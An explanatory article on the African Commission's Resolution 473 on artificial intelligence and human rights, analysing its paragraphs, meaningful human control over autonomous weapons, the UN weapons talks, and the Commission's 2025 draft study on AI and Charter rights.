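# African Commission Resolution 473 on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights

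## The Commission and what Resolution 473 asks of states

Resolution 473 is a set of principles and requests on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and other new technologies. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), the African Union's human rights treaty body, adopted it on 25 February 2021 at the close of an online session. The Commission asks African states to keep these technologies compatible with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, to make sure that people can understand the decisions that affect them, and to keep the most consequential systems under human control. It also promises to study the subject itself, which gave the text its official title, ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). The resolution has a preamble of twenty clauses followed by seven numbered paragraphs, five of which are addressed to states.

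### The Commission and the weight of its resolutions

The African Charter is a treaty that African governments adopted in 1981. It has been in force since 1986 and binds every member of the African Union except Morocco. It contains rights of individuals, such as life, dignity and a fair hearing, and peoples' rights, which belong to whole peoples, such as control over natural resources, development, and peace and security. The Commission, based in Banjul, The Gambia, promotes, protects and interprets these rights. Heads of state and government elect its eleven members, who serve in a personal capacity. The members work part-time, according to ACHPR's *58th and 59th Activity Reports*.

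Resolution 473 rests on two powers in Article 45 of the *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981), which allow the Commission to study human rights problems in Africa and to lay down principles and rules "upon which African Governments may base their legislations". Governments are not obliged to follow them. Lawyers call such texts soft law, and AU Watch's *Soft Law Instruments* suggests that no human rights body shows their spread more clearly than the Commission. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organisation that supports human rights defenders, describes a resolution as the Commission's official position on an issue or situation. A government therefore does not break a treaty merely by ignoring Resolution 473, though the same conduct may well break the Charter.

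One of the two ways a resolution can gain force is through communications, which are complaints to the Commission that a state has violated the *African Charter on Human and Peoples’ Rights*. The commissioners decide these under the Charter, but its articles are short and broad, and Article 60 directs them to draw inspiration from international law and African human rights instruments. They could use Resolution 473 to interpret, for example, the right to receive information when software has shaped a decision. If they find a violation, they recommend remedies, but states may not act on them. *The Status of the findings of the African Commission* (2004) noted concerns about non-compliance, and in its activity reports for November 2024 to October 2025, the Commission wrote that compliance with its decisions "remains low". It had 177 communications pending.

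The other way is through state reports. Under Article 62, each state must report every two years on the measures it has taken to give effect to the Charter, according to ACHPR's *State Reporting Procedures and Guidelines*. The commissioners discuss the report with the government and then issue concluding observations, in which they could ask what the government has done about AI.

They can only ask governments that report. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) lists 7 states as up to date in May 2026, 18 with more than three reports overdue and 6 that had never reported. Four missed reports make a gap of about eight years, so the 18 would not yet have accounted for any of the time since February 2021. allAfrica's *La CADHP appelle à accélérer la mise en oeuvre des engagements* (2026) gives the October figures as 8, 18 and 5; Guinea-Bissau had finally submitted a report.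 ISHR's *ACHPR89* (2026) gives the share of states up to date as 14.81 per cent, which is eight out of 54.

### The concerns in the preamble

Most of the preamble is an uneven list of concerns. In a single clause, the commissioners express concern about autonomous systems outside meaningful human control and about "the use of algorithms in Google, Amazon, Facebook and Android", although Android is a phone operating system and the other three are companies. They don't explain there what is wrong with those algorithms, but they identify some of the problems in later clauses.

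The commissioners address manipulated media, distinguishing deepfakes (AI-made simulations of a person's face, voice or actions) from shallowfakes (made with simple video editing software and no machine learning). They also address online hate speech and a common remedy for it, the removal of content by algorithm. Algorithmic removal may discriminate against particular populations or damage evidence of human rights abuses. For example, a filter that deletes violent footage can delete the only record of a killing.

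In other clauses, the commissioners see the use of AI in criminal justice, policing, immigration, border control, elections and commercial decisions as a threat to life, liberty, equality, assembly and expression. They also raise its effects on work, education, health, social security and access to social services. They cite a 2019 report in which United Nations experts on people of African descent warned that racially biased beliefs persist in decision-making, including in computer algorithms.

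Resolution 473 also lists privacy as a right "under the African Charter". No article of the Charter mentions privacy, so anyone who complains of intrusive surveillance has to argue from a right it does mention, such as the dignity of the person in Article 5, or from another treaty. The same is true of social security. The Commission was reading the Charter broadly here, as it often must with a text from 1981.

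According to the preamble, companies that make or use AI have a significant impact on human rights in Africa, and there is "no comprehensive framework governing their operations". None of the resolution's numbered paragraphs tells companies what to do, so closing this gap falls entirely to states and the African Union. The preamble also expresses the wish that Africans take part in writing the international rules, and that those rules respect "freedom from domination of one people by another", a phrase close to the wording of Article 19 of the Charter. The same wish underlies the resolution's later treatment of imported technology, which the preamble does not mention by name.

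The commissioners see both "opportunities and perils" in AI, and they want its benefits distributed fairly so that it does not deepen inequality.

### The numbered paragraphs

In different paragraphs, the Commission "calls on", "urges" and "appeals to" others, and once it "commits" to something itself. In ordinary diplomatic English, "urges" is slightly stronger than "calls on", but neither creates a duty that the addressee did not already have. With "commits", the Commission makes its own promise, and outsiders can check whether it kept it.

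Paragraph 1 sets out the general rule, calling on states to ensure that the development and use of AI is compatible with the Charter and with other regional and international human rights instruments. It lists eleven principles to uphold, from human dignity and privacy to accountability and economic development. States already have most of this duty, since Article 1 of the Charter obliges them to adopt "legislative or other measures" to give effect to its rights, and that obligation covers computer systems too. Paragraph 1 adds an instruction to examine AI specifically. A government that took it seriously would check a system against the Charter before a ministry bought it. It would also monitor private firms, because the words "development and use" are not limited to the state's own systems. It would have to resolve conflicts among the eleven principles itself, because the Commission did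 not rank them. For example, a credit-scoring system might serve economic development but harm privacy.

In paragraph 2, the Commission urges states to ensure that all AI from other continents is "made applicable to the African context and or adjusted to fit Africa's needs". Taken literally, this covers every phone application from outside Africa, and no government could comply. It also exempts software from elsewhere in Africa, although a system built in Johannesburg on South African data might suit a village in Chad no better than one from California. A workable reading would limit the demand to systems that seriously affect people, especially those that public bodies buy. Compliance would then mean testing these systems on local languages, names, documents and faces, and making vendors fix any failures. The Commission left states to decide who does the testing and who pays for it.

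The paragraph ends with its purpose, which is to address "the global epistemic injustice that currently exists". The commissioners do not define this phrase, but "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and the rest of the text makes the sense clear enough. They want African states and individuals to take part in framing global rules for AI, and they want African norms and values to count in those rules, such as Ubuntu, which a footnote explains as the shared humanity that connects people. The injustice, then, is that other people's knowledge and values go into the systems and the rules, while Africans live with the results and have had no comparable say. If that is right, adapting imported systems deals with only half of the problem, because a state can have a foreign system translated into Hausa or Amharic and still have had no part in deciding what counts as a good outcome for it.

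Some readers will be uneasy about the appeal to African values, since governments sometimes invoke tradition against unpopular minorities. Article 29 of the Charter refers to "positive African cultural values", but the Commission left out the word "positive" here. Paragraph 1 still gives some of the same protection, because it requires a state's AI rules to be compatible with the Charter, whatever values the state writes into them. This includes the guarantee in Article 2 that people enjoy their rights without distinction of race, sex, religion or other status.

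Paragraph 3 would change an ordinary government office more than any other paragraph of the resolution. The Commission urges states to ensure transparency in the use of AI and to ensure that decisions made in its use are "easily understandable to those affected". The second demand requires much more than disclosure. A ministry can announce that it uses a scoring system, or even publish the source code, without helping a farmer understand why she did not get a subsidy. To meet the demand, it has to explain the decision about her, not just the system in general, in a language she reads and in terms she can follow, even if an auditor would be satisfied with less. This still applies when a clerk signs what the machine recommends, because a decision made "in the use of" AI need not be one that the machine took alone.

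Paragraph 3 does not set out a procedure for giving explanations. It does not specify who must explain a decision, how soon, whether in writing or orally, or whether automatically or only on request. It also does not provide for human review, make exceptions for trade secrets or police investigations, or address systems whose results nobody, including the vendor, can explain. On a strict reading, states should not use such systems for decisions about people, which would exclude many machine-learning systems from public administration. On a looser reading, a plain summary of the main factors is enough.

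Governments will probably prefer the looser reading, but it has its own weakness, because a short summary of a complicated model can be easy to understand and also wrong. Paragraph 3 does not require the explanation to match how the system actually reached its result. The Charter could fill part of this gap. Article 9 gives every individual the right to receive information, and Article 7 gives them the right to appeal to competent national organs against violations of fundamental rights. An appeal is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for the decision, so if the commissioners received a suitable communication, they could derive a duty to give reasons from the two articles together, with paragraph 3 in support.

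Paragraph 4 demands less than the paragraphs before it. The Commission calls on states to "work towards" a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI to ensure compliance with the Charter and other regional treaties. It sets no deadline, and a government that has appointed a drafting committee can fairly claim to be working towards such a framework. Given the preamble's statements about companies, full compliance would be a law that covers companies as well as ministries, with some authority to enforce it.

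In paragraph 5 the Commission turns from states to the African Union and regional bodies. It calls on them to put AI on their agendas "urgently", with a view to a regional regulatory framework that answers to the needs of people on the continent. Adding AI to an agenda is easy, but common rules are hard to achieve because they need the agreement of governments with very different resources. The African Union produced a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it is a plan, not regulation. In paragraph 6 the Commission returns to states and appeals to them to keep technologies with far-reaching consequences under meaningful human control.

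In paragraph 7, the Commission commits itself to a study with an African group of experts to develop guidelines and norms on AI and human rights. The study was supposed to provide the detail that paragraph 3 lacks. The Commission released a draft for public comment on 8 April 2025, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2025), more than four years after it made the commitment.

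The study also pleased the resolution's first supporters. On 18 March 2021 the Centre for Human Rights (2021), part of the law faculty at the University of Pretoria, commended the Commission and called its approach "proactive". The Centre expected the study to lead to guidelines that would help law-makers and policy-makers with a complicated subject. It observed that the private sector was adopting most of the AI in Africa and governments were beginning to show an interest, so there was still time to issue guidance before the systems arrived. Its director, Frans Viljoen, wanted African academics and civil society to take an active part in shaping a world influenced by AI, which is close to the Commission's own complaint about whose knowledge counts. The Centre was then campaigning on technology and rights, and its statement welcomes the resolution without examining the wording or mentioning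 the procedure missing from paragraph 3.

### An invented example: a refused disability grant

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a disability applies to a public agency for a monthly grant. The agency scores applicants with software from a company on another continent. The company developed the software using records of applicants in its home country, where nearly everyone has a street address and a bank account. The woman has neither, and the empty fields lower her score. The agency sends her a letter declining her application because her eligibility score is below the threshold.

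Paragraph 3 applies most directly. The letter discloses that a score exists and that hers was too low, but she cannot tell from it what counted against her or what she might correct. Paragraph 2 applies because nobody adjusted an imported system to a country where many people have no street address. Paragraph 1 also applies, and through it the Charter. Article 13 guarantees access to public services "in strict equality of all persons before the law", and Article 18 gives people with disabilities a right to special measures of protection. Paragraph 4 applies if the country has no law on automated decisions. Paragraph 6 applies if a grant counts as "far reaching", which it surely does for a person with no other income.

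All of these duties fall on the state. The company is not a party to the Charter, the Commission addressed no paragraph to it, and nobody can bring a communication against it. It may still be liable under national law or its contract with the agency. Because the duties are the state's, the agency cannot answer the woman by blaming the company. If the company keeps its formula secret, the state should have obtained a right to explanations when it bought the software, or chosen different software.

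Her first step is to ask the agency for its reasons and a new decision. If it refuses, she can go to the tribunal or court with jurisdiction and rely on national law, Articles 7 and 9 of the Charter and, as persuasive support, paragraph 3. The weight judges give to a Commission resolution will vary by country. She cannot skip this stage, because the Commission takes up a complaint only after the complainant has exhausted local remedies, unless these would take unduly long.

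She can send a communication to the Commission in Banjul only after that. It would have to allege violations of the Charter, since she cannot bring a complaint for breach of Resolution 473, and it would use the resolution to argue what the Charter requires of an agency that relies on software. To prove that the system turns down people without addresses more often than others, she would need the agency's figures, because an explanation of her own refusal would not show this. The demand for transparency in the first half of paragraph 3 might help her get them, though the Commission did not mention statistics.

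She should expect to wait. In July 2025 the Commission decided the merits of a complaint about two dams in Sudan whose file number dates from 2013. Many complaints never reach a decision on the merits. In July 2026, according to ACHPR (2026), the commissioners ruled eight of nine communications inadmissible and struck out another twelve because the complainants had not pursued them diligently. If she won, the Commission could recommend that the state reconsider her claim and repair the system, but it would depend on the state to do so. The Endorois, a Kenyan community, won their case in 2009, and civil society groups were still writing to the Commission about implementation of the decision in the 2024–25 reporting year.

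A non-governmental organisation might achieve more by raising the software when the Commission examines the country's state report, provided the country submits one. The commissioners could then question the government about the software and include a recommendation in their concluding observations. That would not get the woman her grant, but it could change the system for later applicants.

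## Meaningful human control and military AI

Paragraph 6 of Resolution 473 calls for human control over technologies with "far reaching consequences for humans". This call comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The Commission took a position on these weapons six years before the resolution, and one of its members has since presented its views to the United Nations (UN) twice.

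### From weapons to all far-reaching technology

Chengeta and Manyatera (2026), in *Examining the jus ad bellum*, date the debate from 2013, when Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, presented the first report on lethal autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council. Two years later the Commission adopted General Comment No. 3, its interpretation of the right to life in Article 4 of the African Charter. It wrote that machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force should be "subject to meaningful human control".

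Because of the "or", this wording also covers weapons that use force without choosing human targets. Under it, someone must control a missile-defence battery that shoots down rockets. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of states' views, reports that several governments would exempt such systems. They argue that certain defensive systems have operated for decades without legal controversy and should not count as autonomous weapons.

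In 2018 the African Group, which speaks for African governments in disarmament talks, made a moral case for meaningful human control. It told UN experts in Geneva that dignity and humanity are "the parents of all human rights", and that it is "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" for people to give up control to machines. On this view, using an autonomous drone would be wrong even if it never hit a bystander, because people had handed over the decision to kill. Heyns (2017) had already argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, and he stressed the importance of a "dignified life" in the African human rights system.

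ACHPR quoted both the general comment and the African Group in the preamble of Resolution 473. Paragraph 6 extends well beyond weapons to software that advises a judge on bail, ranks patients for surgery or scores applications for the disability grant in the earlier example. A government that will never own an autonomous weapon may well buy one of these systems, so nearly every African state has work to do under the wider rule.

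The commissioners also asked for the "emerging norm" of human control to be codified as a human rights principle. By calling the norm emerging, they conceded that it was not yet law. They did not specify whether the codification should be a treaty, such as a protocol to the Charter, or more soft law from the Commission. The sentence making this request also drops the limit to far-reaching consequences, probably through loose drafting, so read literally it would require human control over even minor uses of AI, such as spell-checkers.

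A more serious gap is that paragraph 6 does not specify who must be in control, when, or with what power to intervene. Suppose an armed drone patrols a border for six hours. An engineer set the threshold at which it recognises a fighter, a general chose the area, a lieutenant launched it, and an operator watches the video and can abort an attack. If the drone kills a herder, each of them had some control, but paragraph 6 does not establish whose control should have been meaningful. The answer is probably different in a benefits office, where an official can review a refused grant and pay it late. Control after the decision may be enough there, but it could not undo the herder's death.

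Governments have gone further on weapons. The elements of control that the United Nations collected from their replies include having enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and being able to exercise the judgment the law requires. People should also be able to limit the tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, change the mission, and switch the system off. Several states added that nominal input, which makes no material difference to how the system selects or attacks targets, does not count as control. By that test, the operator with the abort button is in control only if she has the time and information to use it. The list has no legal force, but the commissioners could have drawn on it, and still could, to give paragraph 6 some content.

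The Commission was too hopeful in writing that human control would ensure that the threat to fundamental rights "is averted". allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, cites a UN count of more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones in Sudan between January and October 2026. It adds that such incidents do not establish autonomous targeting, so as far as anyone has shown, people chose those targets. Human control usefully gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but that person can still attack civilians.

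### The draft study on lethal force

The ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) returns to weapons in its section on the right to life. It begins with the general comment's account of an arbitrary killing, which is based on considerations such as appropriateness, justice, predictability, necessity and proportionality. The doubts it raises about autonomous weapons cover much the same points: whether it is appropriate to give a machine power over life and death, whether anyone can predict what it will do, whether it can apply the legal tests for using force, and who will answer for the deaths.

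The drafters' firmest conclusion is about policing. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect another life, and the drafters argue that judging when this is necessary takes context, awareness and intuition. They conclude that this excludes "without exception" any reliance on autonomy or algorithmic decision-making in matters of lethal force. That is stricter than paragraph 6, because it leaves no such machine decisions for a person to supervise. The two positions are compatible if "reliance" means letting the software make the decision. An officer could then use a system that detects a gunman, as long as she decides for herself whether to shoot. The drafters presumably saw no conflict, since they cite the Commission's support for human control immediately afterwards.

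The argument needs some change to apply to war, since soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at that moment. The drafters therefore turn to international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. The drafters write that autonomous weapons "may be incapable" of complying because the rules require human judgment, and that it would also be hard to attribute responsibility for violations. The point about capability is partly a prediction about technology, so better technology could weaken it, but not the African Group's argument from dignity.

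Some of the drafters' concerns bear more directly on Africa. They warn that targeting by facial recognition may misidentify people of colour, that terrorist groups may acquire lethal AI, and that AI may be built into small arms, which already contribute heavily to violations of the right to life in Africa. They also maintain that a state's duty to protect life extends beyond its borders, for example when it sends a drone into a neighbouring country. But they accept the use of robots in dangerous work, and list hostage rescue, bomb disposal and the delivery of medical help among the uses that could save lives.

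### Two submissions to the Secretary-General

In 2024, Solomon Ayele Dersso, the commissioner in charge of the AI study (its "focal point"), wrote to the UN Secretary-General about lethal autonomous weapons in reply to a request under General Assembly resolution 78/241. His activity report, *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations* (Dersso, 2024), summarises his reply. He emphasised that international law, including human and peoples' rights, applies to these weapons and that effective and meaningful human control over them is necessary. He also called for accountability and a remedy when their use leads to violations.

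Dersso drew on Resolution 473 and on what his report calls "General Comment No 4 on the right to life". The general comment on the right to life is No. 3; No. 4 deals with redress for victims of torture. He adds that African Union member states have referred to both texts in UN discussions of autonomous weapons, but he does not name the states. The United Nations printed only the replies that arrived by 25 May 2024, and the Commission's submission is not among them. The UN said it would post later replies on its website, and Dersso's report links to a copy of the submission there.

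The 2025 submission was more ambitious, and the United Nations did print it, in an annex to the Secretary-General's report. Dersso (2025), in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point*, covers military AI in general, including surveillance and targeting software. He starts from Article 23 of the Charter, under which "all peoples shall have the right to national and international peace and security". International law usually treats peace as a matter between states. Dersso argues that if peace is also a right of peoples, a government must consider more than a military system's effect on the stability of states or on relations with other governments. It must also consider whether the system dehumanises people, directs force at vulnerable groups because of biased data, or weakens human oversight.

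Dersso derives a positive duty from this. States must ensure that AI does not contribute to conflict or entrench inequality, and even a state that has attacked nobody must maintain conditions in which people are secure. If a government used AI surveillance to track insurgents in one of its own provinces, no neighbouring state would have grounds to complain, so the surveillance would pass a test based on friendly relations. On Dersso's reading, the people of the province could still object that the system had made them less secure. He also connects peace with the right to development in Article 22, since AI may make governments readier to fight and the damage would fall hardest on poorer regions.

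Dersso's first practical requirement is that military AI comply with Article 23 and with the ban on the use of force in the UN Charter and the African Union's Constitutive Act, as well as with human rights and humanitarian law. Where violence is too limited to count legally as an armed conflict, he adds, those who use AI must still respect human rights standards. He asks for transparency in how states develop, use and transfer the technology, partly so that outsiders can detect bias. When violations occur, he wants both institutions and individuals to be held accountable and victims to receive redress. Finally, he says countries must build and share technical knowledge, because they cannot regulate effectively without it. He gives two recent examples of the problem, the jamming of satellite navigation that affected flights in eastern Congo and the use of armed drones by Islamic State's West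 African branch. He also extends his argument to the mining of the minerals that military AI depends on.

Article 23 supports Dersso's conclusions less directly than he suggests. The sentence after the one he relies on concerns "relations between States", and inequality does not appear in the passage. The Charter also binds only African states, while many of the leading developers of military AI are elsewhere. For them, Article 23 is at most a reason to think differently about peace. Most of his other requirements would still apply without Article 23, since states everywhere already have duties under humanitarian law.

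Human control also has an oddly small place in the 2025 text. Dersso mentions the erosion of human oversight and, in his closing sentence, "the responsibility for exercising human control", but he does not make control one of his requirements. Perhaps he thought the submission on weapons had covered it. But software that recommends targets for an officer to approve raises the same problem as the operator's abort button, because the officer may not have the time or information to disagree.

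### Whether the phrase is any use

Some governments think the search for meaningful human control is a mistake. The United Nations recorded the view, without naming who held it, that focusing on the term is not useful and that no single standard would suit every weapon. The United States is the best-known sceptic. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Such doubts have some basis. If a person had to approve each interception by a missile-defence battery, missiles might get through, whereas a person should certainly have time to think before a strike on a house. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, so a further requirement could seem redundant or likely to prohibit lawful systems.

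Vagueness alone is a weak reason to reject a legal standard. Armies already apply "proportionate" without a formula, and the states' list of elements shows that control can be described in some detail. But meaningful human control lacks proportionality's long history of military practice and court decisions. Thompson Chengeta, the consultant on the Commission's study, published an article on defining meaningful human control in 2016. ACHPR cites the article in the section on the right to life but does not adopt a definition there. The vagueness objection is therefore more damaging to paragraph 6 than to the general comment, because people who work on weapons can at least debate the states' list, while a hospital or welfare office has only the phrase.

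Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) offer a different reply to the claim that existing law is enough. In *Programmed to Obey*, they argue against autonomous weapons even if the machines follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than human soldiers do. This approach is useful because it grants the engineers' best case. The laws of war permit a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter but seldom oblige him to, and he may hold his fire because the fighter is a terrified boy. A machine that attacks every lawful target would kill the boy without breaking any rule. Whether this justifies a ban depends on how often soldiers show such mercy and how many civilian deaths more accurate machines would prevent. The argument from dignity avoids that calculation, which some readers will consider a weakness.

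### The talks in Geneva

In October 2026 countries in the UN General Assembly backed draft resolution L.37, which calls for negotiations on additional rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone were among the sponsors. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

Most African states voted in favour, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. Burundi had opposed the proposal in December 2025. African delegations in Geneva have asked for binding prohibitions and restrictions, and allAfrica cites African Group statements from 2023 and from an experts' meeting that ended on 4 September 2026. The African Union's Peace and Security Council called in 2025 for a common African position on AI and has also endorsed meaningful human control.

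The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members met for a week in November 2026. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that apply force against people. Those categories would be easier to write into a treaty than paragraph 6, although lawyers would still disagree about what "sufficiently" means.

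On 21 November the governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries, none of them African, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but did not succeed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The outcome was less than the African Group had asked for. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

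## The study that the resolution ordered

The Commission began its study in 2023 with an inception workshop. Experts discussed an early version in Nairobi from 2 to 4 May 2024, and Dersso convened a wider consultation in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October, according to Future Media News' *African Commission on Human and People's Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024). The Commission published the draft, which has 123 pages and 555 footnotes, on 8 April 2025 and gave the public only until 8 May to comment.

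Dersso led the study with another commissioner, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, according to *Have your say*, a notice from the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. The Centre ran a project on the study, with Thompson Chengeta as the consultant. Chengeta works on the law of autonomous weapons, and the drafters rely on his articles for several of their more pointed arguments, including some that have little to do with weapons.

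### How the drafters reason

Most of the draft goes through the African Charter right by right. It usually cites the article and some case law, then describes how AI could help people enjoy the right and how it could harm them. States' duties follow from their general obligation under the Charter to respect, protect, promote and fulfil each right. The draft argues that the task of restraining private firms has grown, because human rights law assumed that states held most of the power over people's lives, and large technology companies now hold much of it.

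The method works best on discrimination. Many AI strategies promise to "mitigate" bias, but ACHPR objects that human rights treaties oblige states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination. Suppose a border agency's cameras misidentify dark-skinned travellers five times as often as others. If engineers reduce this to twice as often, they have mitigated the bias, but the travellers can still complain of discrimination. The drafters also doubt that "algorithmic fairness" can satisfy the law, because it relies on statistical measures while discrimination depends on context. They are right about the legal standard, but they do not explain whether a state must switch off a system that still has some bias or may use it while engineers work on the problem.

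Elsewhere the study lists benefits and harms without weighing them. It presents predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, as a way to reduce wrongful arrests and, a paragraph later, as a cause of discriminatory targeting. It says automated tutors can ease staff shortages in schools, but two pages later it reports that Africa has no shortage of teachers, only of resources to support them. On public assembly, however, it concludes that the risks, above all from facial recognition, may outweigh the advantages.

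### The right to a fair trial

Article 7 of the Charter guarantees a hearing before an impartial court, the presumption of innocence, a defence, a prompt trial and an appeal. The study's drafters hope that AI could reduce backlogs, find precedents faster and reveal inconsistencies in past judgments. They also note that courts still use AI very little, so most of the study's section on these rights is a forecast.

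If a man is convicted of burglary after one program matches his face to a video, and is sentenced on the recommendation of another, the drafters' account implies problems under nearly every part of Article 7. Algorithmic systems may undermine the presumption of innocence. His lawyer cannot cross-examine a program. The sentencing software cannot weigh his circumstances as a judge would. On appeal, he has to challenge the lower court's reasoning, which is hard to do when that reasoning relies on an opaque system. The drafters add that such systems may lead to self-incrimination, but do not explain how.

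The point about cross-examination is too broad. Courts have long accepted evidence from machines such as breathalysers, and the defence can question an expert about how they work. The difficulty is serious when no expert can explain the result, or when the vendor refuses to let one try. The argument about appeals is better because it could support a definite rule, though the drafters never quite state it. If an appeal requires reasons, a court should not base its judgment on a system that cannot produce them.

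The section ends with the risks and makes no recommendation. The closest recommendations come some seventy pages later, where the study advises states to assess the human rights impact of AI, create independent regulators and give people information and recourse. It also proposes a model law that would cover algorithmic transparency, and mentions automated decisions as a possible subject for a treaty protocol. None of these recommendations is specific to courts. They don't address whether judges may use sentencing software, or what a defendant should receive if they do. They also don't supply the procedure for explanations that paragraph 3 of the resolution lacks.

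### Peoples' rights, data and minerals

The study's part on peoples' rights is the most distinctive, because other regional human rights treaties have no comparable set of collective rights. Article 19 of the Charter makes all peoples equal and forbids one to dominate another. The study applies this article to what it calls data colonialism, in which mostly non-African companies gather Africans' data, often without proper consent, and keep the profit, much as colonial powers took raw materials. It also warns, under Article 20 on self-determination, that a government dependent on foreign systems may lose some control over its own policies.

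Article 21 gives peoples the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources. It also requires states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies. The phrase "international monopolies" dates from 1981, but it describes a handful of technology companies fairly well.

The drafters also treat data as property under Article 14. Ownership includes the right to use a thing, benefit from what it produces and dispose of it, and the drafters object when companies harvest data without consent or fair compensation. The comparison with raw materials is limited because copying data, unlike mining copper, does not deplete it. If a company copies a million recordings of Yoruba speech, the speakers still have their language and their recordings, but they lose control of the data and a share of the profit. One speaker's recordings are worth almost nothing,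 while a whole language's may be worth a great deal, which is a reason to prefer a collective right to an individual one.

Article 21 entitles a dispossessed people to recover its property and to receive adequate compensation, but someone has to collect on the people's behalf. The study's part on peoples' rights does not explain what recovery would mean once a company has trained a model on the data, or whether the money should go to the speakers, a community body or the state. The study also advises research institutions to publish their datasets openly, and it cites with approval an open collection of Kinyarwanda speech from the Rwandan start-up Digital Umuganda. Foreign companies can also use open data without paying. Openness may still be worthwhile, especially for small African developers, but the study does not discuss how it conflicts with a people's right to compensation.

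Critical minerals are natural resources in the ordinary sense, so they need no such comparison. According to ACHPR, companies often extract the minerals used in AI and robotics on inequitable terms, so outsiders benefit while local communities bear environmental damage and receive too little compensation. The drafters cite the Commission's Working Group on Extractive Industries for this. According to ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 81st Ordinary Session* (2024), the Commission held a panel on critical minerals on 23 October 2024, during its 81st session in Banjul, which ran from 17 October to 6 November.

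The legal case here is strong, but it depends little on AI. The same minerals go into telephones and car batteries, and a state's duties at the mine do not depend on what the buyer makes. The drafters also mostly criticise foreign companies, although they mention weak regulation and political instability at home. A government usually grants the mining licence. If it sells the rights cheaply, or withholds the revenue from the people who live there, their complaint under the Charter is against their own state. The recommendations mention minerals only in a passage about a future African treaty.

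### Existing law, companies and African values

The drafters believe that existing human rights law applies to AI but is insufficient. They describe data protection laws as scattered and inadequate, and they see gaps where machines make decisions that people used to make. To support the claim about gaps, they cite Chengeta's article on autonomous weapons. A gap in weapons law is poor evidence of a gap in welfare or banking law, and the drafters' own analysis of fair trials suggests that a court could resolve much using the Charter alone.

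ICNL's *Comments and Input*, written with four members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa, similarly objects that the drafters had not examined how existing laws deal with AI or whether better enforcement would be enough. The draft does not answer this criticism. It names Nigeria's and Rwanda's data protection rules in a footnote but does not assess them. It offers Europe as a model with equally little analysis, and it describes the Council of Europe's AI convention as still being developed, then as "recently adopted" eight pages later.

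The draft study tries to close the gap that the resolution left on companies. The Charter imposes duties on individuals, such as respecting others and considering the community, and the draft argues that these duties can bind technology developers, including companies. Earlier, the draft treats this as an open question that needs careful legal interpretation, but it never supplies that interpretation. Even if the argument is right, nobody can bring a communication against a company, so the duty would matter mainly in national courts or as a reason for states to regulate. The draft also mentions the individual's duty not to jeopardise national security, and the danger is that a government could cite this duty against someone who builds an encrypted messaging service.

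They support the argument with non-binding standards, chiefly the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, under which companies should respect rights and provide remedies for harm. This is the safer basis because those principles were written for companies.

The drafters want ethics to fill gaps in the law, clarify which harms need regulation, and set a standard above the legal minimum. They want it to draw on African values as well as Western ones. The values they name, such as solidarity and respect, are so widely accepted that they give an engineer little idea of what to change. Their discussion of old age is more useful. In many African cultures the family looks after its elders, and the drafters ask whether machines will speed the decline of this practice. A designer who shared this concern might build a device that tells a daughter when her father has missed his medicine,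 instead of a chatbot that makes her visits seem unnecessary.

Values can also conflict with rights. The drafters quote the Charter's duty to protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community", and they warn that surveillance endangers sexual minorities where the law does not protect them. A government hostile to those minorities could cite that duty to justify such surveillance. The drafters should have stated that non-discrimination prevails.

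### The recommendations

ACHPR proposes that the Commission first issue two declarations, one on civilian and one on military AI, and then draft a model law that parliaments could adapt. The last step would be a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves the details to later protocols. The Commission has already adopted a model law on access to information, in 2013, and a declaration on freedom of expression, in 2019. It needs no government's consent to adopt such texts, but states must negotiate and ratify a convention.

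The drafters cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as one precedent and praise its ability to adapt to new threats. It is an unfortunate choice, because the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons held under the convention are slow.

The Commission's existing special rapporteurs and working groups would examine how AI affects the subjects they cover. The Commission would also create a working group and a special rapporteur for AI. The special rapporteur could investigate violations and question governments, which would give complainants someone to approach. The Commission's eleven members serve part-time, so they would have to make room for this work.

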